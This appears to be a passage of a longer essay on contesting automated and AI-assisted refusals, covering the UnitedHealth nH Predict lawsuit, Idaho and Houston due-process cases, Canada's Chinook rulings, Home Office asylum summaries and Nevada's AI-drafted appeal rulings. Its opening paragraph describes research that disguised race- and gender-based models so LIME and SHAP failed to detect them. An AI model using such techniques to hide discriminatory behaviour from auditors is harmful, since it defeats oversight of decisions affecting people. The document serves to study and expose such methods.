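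An operator can also deceive people deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built programs that used only race to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, and only gender to rate loan applicants in Germany. They then disguised the programs. They report that LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for anyone in the test data, although the programs discriminated as completely as before.

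The experiment shows that an appellant can't rely on a clean result from a standard explanation tool if the other side controls the system. The researchers set out to deceive the tools, so their experiment is not evidence that any bank or department does so. A list of past decisions would have exposed the Florida program immediately, because it put every African American defendant in one category and everyone else in the other. An examiner should therefore compare test results with decisions the operator has made about real people.

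### Ways to limit the choice

Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to trust operators with this discretion should require models that people can inspect. If the bank had to publish its formula, the customer would immediately see the 12 points for her postcode. This works well for scoring systems, which are often simple enough to print on a page. It helps less when a language model reads free text, because nobody can reduce the model's behaviour to a list of weights. An office could also use an inspectable score alongside an AI summary that no one can inspect in this way.

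Another answer is to give people a right to rerun the system. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's highest court came close to this when it suggested that agencies tell people how different data would have changed the result. But an agency that picks the data can report the effect of income and leave out the effects of other facts, so the customer needs to choose some of the changes herself. Even then, if the system uses 40 facts, it would take 40 reruns to change each fact once and another 780 to change every pair, so she would need either a strong suspicion about which facts mattered or an automated search.

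Independent examiners can run that search, and a court or regulator can let them see trade secrets without making the secrets public. They can also study thousands of decisions, which no single appellant can do. But their findings may not answer the appellant's question. Showing that a system is accurate on average doesn't establish why it refused her, and testing a demonstration version may reveal nothing about the version in use. Bordt and colleagues leave open how such examinations should work.

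### The nH Predict documents

An American lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth shows which of these materials a court may order a company to hand over. UnitedHealth offers Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs allege that the company used a program called nH Predict, instead of physicians, to refuse nursing-facility care after a hospital stay. The program uses data on similar patients to estimate how long a patient will stay and what help they will need afterwards.

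UnitedHealth denies the allegation. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. The company says only medical directors, who are physicians, refuse care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. It had about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors.

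In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the plaintiffs pursue their claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. The main question became whether UnitedHealth had kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

The plaintiffs also allege that the contract required UnitedHealth to list accurately all the bases for a refusal, which would amount to a contractual duty to give faithful reasons. The company answers that the plaintiffs haven't pointed to a specific provision, and cites one that promises a written statement explaining why it refused. Patients in nursing facilities first receive a notice that their coverage is ending, and get a detailed explanation only if they appeal.

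The two sides then disagreed about which documents the plaintiffs could have. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with a stage limited to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. On 9 March 2026, she ruled on a long list of further requests in the court's *Order* (2026). The table summarises her rulings. In it, naviHealth is the UnitedHealth company that uses nH Predict.

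| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017, and all documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, because the plaintiffs had no evidence against a sworn statement that the tool isn't used there; documents about compliance with general medical standards, because the request was too broad |
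| Design | Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians; the developers' names | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it, because they were not relevant to the contract claims |
| Money | Documents about buying naviHealth to handle claims for care after hospital, or about projected savings on them | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits, because they were not relevant to damages |
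| Investigations | Documents about government investigations of nH Predict or other AI tools used on these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools, because the request was too broad |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on these claims; the names of those who decided to end coverage for 300 patients | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees, because the plaintiffs had not shown enough need; thousands of other names, because of the burden |
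| Oversight | Documents from the company's AI Review Board about nH Predict, and the members' names | Nothing |

Elkins withheld the source code on grounds of relevance, not secrecy. Her reasoning fits the contract claim. If nH Predict replaced the physicians, UnitedHealth broke its promise even if every prediction was accurate. The quality of the code doesn't matter if the physicians ignored the tool. The plaintiffs can still study what the company intended and what its employees did, but the ruling leaves them without the material for a counterfactual test.

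They may still be able to show that the predictions drove refusals, for example by comparing the departure date nH Predict gave for each patient with the date coverage ended. If the dates usually match, the program looks responsible. But the match could also come from scheduling. UnitedHealth says coordinators use the predictions to help schedule reviews, after which it refers doubtful cases to physicians. If nH Predict gives day 17 as a patient's departure date, the coordinator might review the case that day. Refusals would then cluster around the predicted dates even if physicians never saw the predictions.

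A better test compares patients in similar condition who were reviewed at similar points in their stay. Write R for a refusal, *c* for the patient's condition, *t* for the day of the review and E for the fact that the predicted date has passed. If the prediction influences refusals, one would expect

P(R | c, t, E) > P(R | c, t, not E).

This requires good records of each patient's condition, because nH Predict may predict short stays for some patients for the same medical reasons that lead physicians to refuse more care. Evaluations that rewarded employees for keeping stays close to the prediction would be easier to interpret, as would messages in which a manager insisted on the predicted date after a physician objected.

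Elkins also let the plaintiffs look for changes over time. UnitedHealth had objected to producing documents from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. She replied that a change in its practices could be circumstantial evidence, and cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase doesn't show the effect of nH Predict alone, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. Internal documents might separate these effects.

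This evidence takes a lot of work to obtain. Before the order, UnitedHealth reported that it had collected 37,749 documents for review and produced nearly 55,000 pages. It later got more time to produce the additional material, and the plaintiffs did not object. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class, and an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027.

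Those dates may have moved. In August the plaintiffs complained that UnitedHealth was introducing a new defence only weeks before their expert evidence was due. A minute entry from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) records that, at a hearing on 1 September, Elkins allowed the defence, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose a new timetable. The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict determined any refusal. The plaintiffs filed the case in November 2023, and three of the eight named plaintiffs are now the estates of people who have died.

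A patient appealing for two more weeks in a nursing facility can't wait for this process. A class action could help future patients, but only if somebody funds several years of litigation, and the company may change the program in the meantime.

### Secret formulas in Idaho and Houston

The US Constitution also forbids public bodies from depriving people of certain benefits or jobs without due process, which generally includes notice of the reasons and a fair chance to answer them. Two courts have applied this rule to formulas that the people affected couldn't examine.

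*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health care for people on low incomes and some people with disabilities. The state used a formula to set an annual care budget for each adult with a developmental disability. When some budgets fell sharply, the state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. Litigation forced the state to disclose it, and the plaintiffs' experts could then examine how it was built. The state had started with a small set of past records and discarded about two-thirds of them because of errors and gaps. In 2016 the federal court held that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process. It also found fault with the notices people received and the appeal procedure.

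In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, teachers challenged scores that a private company, SAS, calculated from their students' test results. The school district used low scores as a ground for ending teachers' contracts but didn't verify them. SAS kept its equations and source code secret, and the teachers' expert testified that nobody could check a score without them. In 2017 a federal judge let the due process claim go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct.

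The district had also said it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because the calculation compared teachers with each other. Correcting one score meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score. A right to a rerun would therefore be expensive for any system that ranks people. An examiner could estimate the effect of one change without issuing new scores to everyone, but would still need the full data and the program.

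The courts dealt with secrecy differently. In Idaho, disclosure let experts find specific faults in the formula. In Houston, the judge accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but reasoned that the proper remedy would then be to overturn the district's policy of relying on them. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores that remained unverified. The Houston approach protects people even when nobody can inspect the system, but they still don't learn what produced their scores.

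The UnitedHealth case differs mainly in its legal claim. The Idaho participants and Houston teachers complained that they couldn't check a calculation, so its details were central. UnitedHealth's customers must prove that the company broke a promise about who would decide, so the court let the company withhold the rules and code. An appellant's access to a system may therefore depend less on how important the system was than on whether a public body or a private company refused her.

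In both due process cases, a formula produced a number, and the dispute was about whether anyone could trust or check it. Neither case tested whether a written rationale was faithful. A department that uses a language model can attach a fluent explanation to every decision, which might satisfy a court that looked only for an intelligible notice. The reasoning in Houston suggests a stricter standard, because an explanation that nobody can verify leaves the recipient in much the same position as an unverifiable score.

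### Finding out that AI was used

The Idaho participants and the Houston teachers at least knew that a formula existed. Many applicants don't know that a tool was used, and courts may expect them to prove that it affected the decision before they have any records of its use.

A law-firm article published by Mondaq describes two Canadian cases involving the immigration department's processing tool, Chinook. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), an officer refused an open work permit. The applicant inferred that software had made the decision because the officer had decided quickly and had given similar reasons for refusing her relatives. The Federal Court called this speculation and noted that different reasons would have been more worrying, since the family had relied on the same supporting documents. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), the court found no evidence that the officer had used Chinook at all. It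 added that using the tool raises no issue of fairness or reasonableness without "clear evidence".

The court's point about similar reasons is sound, since careful reading and a stock sentence can both produce them. Courts also have good reason not to investigate whenever an applicant suspects software, since departments now use it on most files. But the rule is hard on an applicant whose suspicion is correct, because she needs clear evidence to challenge the use of the tool, and the department holds the logs, prompts and drafts that could supply it. The article suggests that applicants may have to hire a computing expert and question the decision-maker, which few visa applicants can afford.

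Kémy Adé had two unusual clues, the mention of generative AI in her letter and the duties she had never performed. If a summary merely omits something, the applicant may have neither clue.

The British asylum system raises this problem on a large scale. The Home Office, the interior ministry, uses one AI tool to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews and another to answer caseworkers' questions about conditions in different countries. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group on 12 October 2026, reports that claimants are not told about either tool. The report says that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o and that all asylum caseworkers have had the summarising tool since April 2026.

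In its pilot, the Home Office removed 9% of the summaries because they were too inaccurate or incomplete. Its specialists later checked 203 summaries produced between April and July 2026. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed the first check. Specialists reviewed 56 a second time, and 30 failed again, about 15% of the original 203. Open Rights Group estimates that the Home Office processed 70,000 cases in those months, so the specialists checked about 0.3% of them.

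If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the 22% failure rate would have a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 28%, and the 15% rate an interval of 10% to 20%. Both intervals are above 9%, but the comparison with the pilot is uncertain because the Home Office may have counted failures differently. A failed summary also doesn't imply a wrong decision, because the caseworker may have noticed the mistake or the mistake may have been unimportant.

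The more serious weakness is the definition of failure. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the department's explanation of its marking form. A summary fails if the specialist finds it useless for an overview of the case or gives it a low score for factual consistency. The specialist also scores whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor score there can't by itself make it fail. A readable and accurate summary that omits a threat to the claimant's life could therefore pass, unless the specialist decided that the omission made it useless.

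The claimant is the person most likely to notice such an omission. Illingworth points out that the claimant can correct the record of her interview but can't see its summary. If the refusal letter doesn't mention something she said, she can quote the transcript in her appeal. The quotation may persuade a tribunal to believe her, but it won't show whether the caseworker overlooked the passage or never received it because the summary left it out.

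A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers decide claims and use AI only to help them navigate interview records and policy information, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department said that it monitors the tools and has promised to publish new evaluations. The Home Office's *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, adds that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide.

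Caseworkers who follow that instruction can catch a bad summary, but the pilot gives some reason to doubt that they do follow it. Those who had a summary spent 23 fewer minutes on average reviewing the transcript, a 32% reduction. Illingworth infers that the summary was partly replacing the transcript. That is plausible but not certain, since an overview can also help someone read a long document faster. The pilot's summaries were also harder to check because they didn't show where each statement appeared in the transcript.

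The department gives a different justification for not informing claimants. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, told Parliament in *Asylum* that "no process and/or tooling details are currently released to asylum claimants" and that AI had not changed this. The comparison with other office tools is weak because an AI summary, unlike a word processor, selects which parts of a claimant's interview to show. A legal opinion described in Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* concludes that withholding this information is probably unlawful on grounds of procedural fairness. The opinion doesn't bind a court, and Open Rights Group, which commissioned it, campaigns against the tools.

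Useful records may already exist. In a second answer a day later, *Asylum*, Norris (2026) told Parliament that all questions put to the tool are logged and that officials can audit them. But a claimant who doesn't know about the tools has no reason to request the logs. General information is also hard to get. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, ruled that the Home Office could withhold information about how it had evaluated the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The Commissioner accepted exemptions for policy-making and for information that others had supplied in confidence.

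An inspection may reveal more. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office, has asked Open Rights Group for information while drawing up next year's topics, the group told WIRED. The inspector would not confirm whether the tools are under consideration. For an individual claimant, a simpler remedy would be to attach the summary to her file and tell her that the caseworker had it. She could then compare it with her interview before the decision or during an appeal. Some claimants would dispute trivial errors, which would take up caseworkers' time, but the department would not have to reveal any source code.

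### What each kind of access allows

With a copy of the summary, the claimant could find an omission but not prove that it caused the refusal. An appellant who obtains one kind of evidence also may not get another that seems less intrusive. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs will see internal messages about nH Predict, but the March order doesn't let them rerun it.

| Access | What the appellant can test | What she still can't establish |
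|---|---|---|
| The letter only | Whether the stated facts about her are true, and whether the stated ground could justify the decision | What caused the decision, or whether AI had any part in it |
| Her file, with the official's notes and any AI summary | Whether the stated facts appear in her documents, whether the notes match the letter, and whether the summary added or omitted anything | Whether the official relied on the summary, or how a score weighed the facts |
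| Reruns of the system | Whether the stated reason changes the result, and whether an unmentioned fact that she suspects also changes it | The effect of facts that nobody thought to vary, the official's own judgment, or whether the system behaves the same way outside the test |
| Internal documents | Who was supposed to decide, what instructions and targets they had, how long they spent, and how often they departed from the tool's output | How the tool treated the facts of her case, unless the documents include its output for her |
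| The model itself, with its prompts, settings and logs | In a points system, the contribution of every fact; in a language model, the exact text it received and the effect of as many changes as an expert can run | A complete account of why a large model responded as it did, or what the official was thinking |

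## What real appeals have exposed

Most appellants have little more than the refusal letter and their own documents, yet some groups nearly always win. These success rates are a good reason to suspect the refusals, but much weaker evidence about the stated reasons. Rulings and press reports on individual cases better show what appeals uncover.

### Overturned refusals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers usually require prior authorisation, or approval in advance, for expensive care. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines requests made in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where people recover from an illness, injury or operation. The 19 insurers in the review refused 12% of the requests. Patients and their healthcare providers appealed 18% of the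 refusals and won 95% of the appeals.

The UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, which uses nH Predict, processed half of the requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves, and patients won 97% of their appeals against its refusals. According to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, UnitedHealth reversed its decision in 99.7% of the appeals it received.

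The sample covers about 86% of people in Medicare Advantage, according to the medical society PALTmed (2026), but nursing-facility admissions are not typical. The American Hospital Association reports that in a companion review, insurers overturned 43% of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals.

Across all kinds of care, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the research organisation KFF. Patients appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a success rate of 67% for 2025.

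Appeals may not have become less successful, because KFF compiled the two figures differently. The 2024 figure pools the appeals that insurers reported to the federal government. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers. KFF weighted each insurer's percentage by its membership, since insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received. Suppose two insurers have equal membership, and one overturns 900 of 1,000 appealed refusals while the other overturns 4 of 10. The success rate is 89.5% if the appeals are pooled, but 65% if the insurers are weighted by membership. Federal guidance also tells insurers to include in the newer figures appeals to outside reviewers, who see only refusals that the insurer has already upheld once.

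A successful appeal doesn't prove that the insurer's original decision was wrong given the information it had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the patient supplied later. Insurers also have a reason to reverse refusals at the first appeal. In Medicare Advantage, any refusal that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look closely at the first appeal.

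None of these figures shows whether AI made or explained a refusal. In *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, the care providers' association LeadingAge nevertheless blames contractors' algorithms for the 97% figure. The inspector general's summary raises concerns about contractors' training and oversight but doesn't mention algorithms. The summary is also about admissions, whereas nH Predict mainly forecasts how long a patient will stay.

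The often-repeated 90% error rate for nH Predict is an allegation by the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, based on how often appeals succeed. Even if they are right about the appeals, 90% is not the share of all the program's predictions that were wrong.

### From overturned refusals to unfaithful reasons

Most people who receive a refusal don't appeal, and nobody knows how their appeals would have ended. Out of 1,000 refusals at the inspector general's rates, patients appeal 180 and overturn 171. Another 9 refusals survive an appeal, and 820 never face one. If all 820 would have survived, appeals by everyone would overturn only the same 171 refusals, or 17.1%. If none would have survived, they would overturn 991, or 99.1%. In general, if patients appeal a share *a* of refusals and win a share *v* of their appeals, then

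av ≤ share overturned if everyone appealed ≤ av + (1 − a).

The true figure would be near the bottom of the range if only people with strong cases appealed. It would be near 95% if the decision to appeal had nothing to do with the strength of the case, for instance because the other patients were too ill to appeal or didn't know how. If the other 820 patients had appealed and won half as often (47.5% of the time), about 56% of all refusals would have been overturned. KFF's 2024 figures give an even wider range, from 9.3% to 97.8%, because fewer people appealed.

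The share of unfaithful rationales is more uncertain still. Let U stand for an unfaithful rationale, O for a refusal that a patient got overturned and N for any other refusal. Then

P(U) = P(U | O) × P(O) + P(U | N) × P(N).

The inspector general's figures put P(O) at 0.171 and P(N) at 0.829, but they don't determine the other two terms on the right. The insurers might have refused all 1,000 patients on the medical grounds they gave, then reversed 171 refusals after receiving better records, in which case every rationale would be faithful. Or they might have refused all 1,000 to meet a spending target and had staff find medical grounds afterwards, in which case every rationale would be unfaithful. The appeals could have ended the same way in both cases. A higher overturn rate wouldn't show which explanation was right, since both would still be possible if every patient appealed and won.

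Investigating only the successful appeals would reveal little about the overall share of unfaithful rationales. If an investigator found that 40% of the 171 overturned refusals had unfaithful rationales, that would be about 68 refusals, or 6.8% of the total. The other 829 rationales could all be faithful or all unfaithful, so the overall share could be anywhere from 6.8% to 89.7%. A modest random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed, would be more informative.

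### Attacking the tool or attacking the reasons

Court rulings contain details that these statistics lack, because judges usually compare an officer's reasons with the applicant's evidence. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews five Federal Court of Canada rulings on refusals that involved Chinook. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool without AI, but the rulings are relevant to AI-written reasons because officers can use the tool's ready-made grounds for refusal.

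Two of the applicants made the tool one of their main complaints and lost. One, an Iranian entrepreneur who wanted to start a lift and escalator business, argued in the Federal Court case *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) that AI had produced the refusal. Justice Henry Brown found that an officer had made it. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the material, which conflicts with IRCC's description of Chinook, but considered this irrelevant because the question was whether the decision was reasonable. In his view, a test based on the use of AI would "elevate process over substance".

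The ruling doesn't explain a mismatch between the refusal letter and the officer's notes. The letter said the officer wasn't satisfied that Haghshenas would leave Canada, but the notes were almost entirely about his business plan. They objected, for example, that it forecast a first-year profit of more than $540,000 without evidence of any clients. A poor business plan doesn't in itself show that someone will overstay. The officer may have suspected that the unrealistic plan hid another motive for coming, or may have picked a standard ground that didn't fit. Whether the stated rationale was faithful depends on which of these happened, but the judge didn't need to decide that.

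The Federal Court's *Raja v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) shows that proving an officer's statement false may not help the applicant. Afzal Raja, who owned a restaurant in Iran, wanted to open another in Ontario. The officer wrote that the new company's articles of incorporation did not list him as a director, but they did. Justice Shirzad Ahmed called this a minor error, because the documents still didn't show how much of the company Raja owned and the officer had also relied on other grounds. Ahmed found no evidence that Chinook had made the process unfair.

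Ahmed could decide from the papers whether the remaining grounds were reasonable, but not whether the officer would have approved the application after noticing Raja's name. To find that out, someone would have had to put the corrected fact to the officer, as in a counterfactual test, and even then the officer's answer might have been a guess.

Applicants did better when they showed that the reasons didn't fit their evidence. In the Federal Court's *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an industrial engineer wanted to study for an MBA. A letter from his employer promised him a higher position afterwards, but the officer objected that it didn't mention a higher salary. Justice Sébastien Grammond found the officer's main reasons "devoid of logic". Much of the rest was boilerplate that Grammond had seen in many other refusals and that appeared to come from Chinook.

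We can learn more about faithfulness from the government lawyer's attempts to explain two of the officer's findings than from the boilerplate. She pointed out that the engineer's present duties matched those in his employer's letter almost word for word, so the officer might have thought the engineer's job wouldn't change. Grammond rejected this because the officer hadn't mentioned the comparison and nobody knew whether it had played any part. The government didn't defend the officer's other finding, that there was too little evidence of funds, and said the officer had really meant that the course wasn't worth its cost. If so, the officer stated one ground but acted on another. But this was the lawyer's interpretation, made after the refusal, so it isn't good evidence of what the officer thought.

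Five days later, Grammond decided *Khosravi v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) in the Federal Court. Kimia Khosravi had left engineering to work in tourism and wanted a diploma in hotel management so she could build a resort on family land in northern Iran. The officer dealt with her study plan in three stock sentences, writing in one that the course seemed redundant given her earlier studies and employment. Grammond thought the notes suggested that the officer had considered a few selected facts and "generated boilerplate reasons by ticking boxes".

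This comes close to a finding about how the rationale arose, but Grammond inferred it from the mismatch between the notes and the application. He had no evidence from the officer or the software, and he wrote that he didn't know whether Chinook was responsible. The rationale may still have been faithful, if the officer overlooked Khosravi's hotel plan and really considered the course redundant.

Stock wording makes it harder to tell whether the stated reasons were the real ones. The notes on Haghshenas, Raja and the student Fatemah Mehrara contain almost the same sentence about weighing the factors and not being satisfied that the applicant will leave. Three officers could have reached that conclusion honestly, since the law requires temporary residents to leave. But a sentence that fits a lift installer, a restaurant owner and a student explains very little about why any of them was refused.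 Judges don't object to such wording in itself, but in a later case the Federal Court criticised the refusal of a student named Shaikh because the boilerplate came with no analysis and with a statement that directly contradicted his evidence.

### What the officer in *Mehrara* could be asked

The Federal Court's *Mehrara v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) involved the most thorough attempt to find out what Chinook had done. Mehrara had trained in chemical engineering and run a production business in Iran until the pandemic halted it. She wanted a management degree to help her start again. The officer questioned the plan's logic and asked why a self-employed person would study, although her application explained that the company had stopped operating. Justice Michael Battista set the refusal aside because the officer hadn't explained why she doubted such detailed evidence.

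Mehrara's side had also submitted 1,105 pages about Chinook from Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who studies automation, and had cross-examined the officer. One issue was Chinook's risk indicators, which warn officers about patterns that the department associates with fraud and other problems. Another program can help identify these patterns by searching past applications with bad outcomes. The officer testified that she didn't know what the risk indicators were, and the case system recorded none for Mehrara. Together, these facts are fairly good evidence that no indicator influenced the refusal, so the questioning helped rule out one possible cause.

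Other possible causes were harder to check. Chinook spreadsheets can include an officer's working notes, temporary reminders made before the decision, but IRCC deleted the tool's material every day. Battista held that the deleted material wasn't relevant to Mehrara's case. He reasoned that a court reviews an officer's final reasons, not the earlier thoughts recorded in working notes, and that judicial review would become unworkable if judges had to examine every passing thought. But he warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly when an application has risk indicators.

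He also refused to drop the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. Mehrara's lawyers had estimated how little time the officer had for her file, but their estimate rested on untested assumptions. She could still win without the spreadsheet, because an applicant can rebut the presumption by pointing to important evidence that the reasons don't address.

According to Administrative Law Matters, the ruling entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about such tools. Karas and Asadi conclude that, in practice, a challenger must connect the tool to a specific error. That is sensible advice for winning a case, but it makes an appeal less likely to reveal what caused the refusal. If an applicant's documents clearly contradict the refusal, the judge can set it aside without learning how the officer reached it. Without such a contradiction, the applicant has little basis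 for requesting the tool's records.

### The nonexistent ruling in *Horvath*

*Horvath*, the November 2026 case in which a refugee tribunal quoted a ruling that didn't exist, left the question of causation more clearly open. Dezso Horvath, a Hungarian, had received refugee protection in 2016. Canadian authorities later learned that Hungary had issued a warrant against him for harassment. The tribunal had to decide whether this was a serious crime, and it quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts consistently treated criminal harassment as one.

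Fleury (2026), in *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR*, reports that the government's lawyer, when asked at the hearing, admitted that he had noticed the problem too and called it a typing error. Justice Angus Grant didn't accept this, because the tribunal had quoted a seemingly conclusive answer to the main question from a source that Grant couldn't find, which went beyond leaving out a reference. Grant also criticised the tribunal for ignoring Horvath's reported sentence of 180 hours of community work.

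Horvath's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doubts that AI was involved and told Mach that the issue hadn't come up in the case. He thinks the tribunal misunderstood some of the many rulings that the government had sent it. The board that runs the tribunal says it directs members not to use AI when they write decisions. The member may not have complied, but a nonexistent quotation doesn't prove AI use, because people were misquoting rulings long before language models existed. Mach (2026) reports in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* that judges' citations aren't always reliable either.

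Grant didn't know where the quotation came from or what role it played in the member's decision, and its role mattered more to him. This second uncertainty is about faithfulness, because the member may have relied on the quotation, or may have decided on other grounds that harassment was serious and added the quotation as support. Grant treated this uncertainty as a reason to find the decision unreasonable, so Horvath didn't have to resolve it.

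In *Raja*, by contrast, the false statement concerned a side issue, and the refusal stood. A false reason therefore seems to help an appellant most when it concerns the question that decides the case.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Litigation over home care in Arkansas appears to have gone further. In 2016 the state began using a formula instead of nurses' judgment to set the weekly hours of help that elderly and disabled people received under Medicaid. A nurse filled in a long assessment, and software used about 60 of the items to place each person in a category that determined their hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, saw her weekly care fall from 56 hours to 32.

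Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court. When its lawyers examined the state's witnesses, they reportedly learned that the software didn't follow the method the state said it was using. According to Lecher, the vendor had installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes-related problems. A separate mistake in coding cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

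In the best-known ruling in the dispute, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order against the formula because the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice before adopting it. The account of the software errors therefore depends on the reported testimony, not on a finding in that ruling.

If the account is right, the state's explanation was unfaithful, and an outsider could demonstrate it. Suppose the official formula puts a woman with diabetes in a category that receives 40 hours a week, but the software gives her 32. With only the nurse's answers, the formula and the software's result, an expert could calculate her hours by hand and show that the formula didn't produce the decision. If the expert then ran the software again without her diabetes, the result would stay at 32, which would confirm the fault.

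The method works because the formula has one correct result for each set of answers. When a language model weighs an asylum interview or a study plan, there is no official calculation to compare with its output. Even if its instructions require it to consider a study plan, an expert can't work out by hand which decision it should have reached, and would have to rely on reruns and records. The nearest equivalent to the Arkansas test is to check whether definite rules were followed, for example whether the model received the whole file or used the right income limit.

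### AI-drafted appeal rulings in Nevada

AI can also write the ruling on an appeal, and the reasons in that ruling, which are supposed to correct a bad refusal, may then need testing too. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes Nevada's plan for a Google system to draft rulings on unemployment appeals. The plan fell behind schedule because the system wasn't accurate enough.

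The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the state's employment department would start using the $2.6 million tool within weeks. A human referee still holds the hearing and must approve each draft. According to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in the same publication, the department has since introduced the tool, and claimants can't opt out.

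When the department tried the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents. The department's director says staff have fixed both problems. The contract requires at least 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. At 90%, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 drafts with the wrong decision. If referees noticed and corrected 80 of them, 20 people or employers would still receive wrong rulings.

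The 90% requirement applies to the decision, so a draft can meet it even if its rationale is unfaithful. Suppose a worker dismissed for lateness claims benefits, and the tool drafts a refusal, citing two warnings she ignored. An examiner could remove the warnings from the transcript and see whether the draft changes. If the tool still recommends refusal, and there was no other sufficient ground, the warnings probably didn't cause the recommendation, even if they justify it.

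That test covers the tool but not the referee, who heard the witnesses and may have had other grounds for approving the same result. A referee who decides before reading the draft could sign it because they agree with the result, without noticing that its reasons differ from theirs. The department could make this easier to detect by asking referees to record a provisional decision and its main ground before they see the draft. It could also keep the draft and the referee's changes. Otherwise, a claimant who appeals again will see only the final text.

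Time pressure makes careful review less likely. The tool takes about five minutes, and a spokesperson said human review could add 10 to 30 more, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes. Without AI, a simple ruling can take as little as 10 minutes, so the tool saves time on easy cases only if the referee's review is very short. On cases that used to take several hours, it could save a lot of time even with a thorough review, but omissions are hardest to notice in those cases.

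### Four kinds of fault

The faults in these cases can be sorted by what the appellant managed to show. Some cases appear more than once.

| Fault | What the appellant showed | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | Something in the reasons was untrue | *Raja*, *Horvath* and the refusal of Kémy Adé |
| Unanswered evidence | The reasons didn't deal with important evidence | *Khosravi*, *Mehrara* and *Kumar* |
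| Boilerplate | Stock sentences took the place of reasons about this applicant | *Safarian*, *Khosravi* and Shaikh's case |
| Hidden cause | Something other than the stated reason or method produced the result | Arkansas, according to reported testimony |

An appellant can usually use her own file to prove that a decision relied on a false fact or failed to address evidence. Boilerplate is easiest to recognise for a judge or lawyer who has read many similar refusals. Proving that a decision had a hidden cause requires evidence about how it was made, which in Arkansas came from the state's witnesses and the details of its formula.

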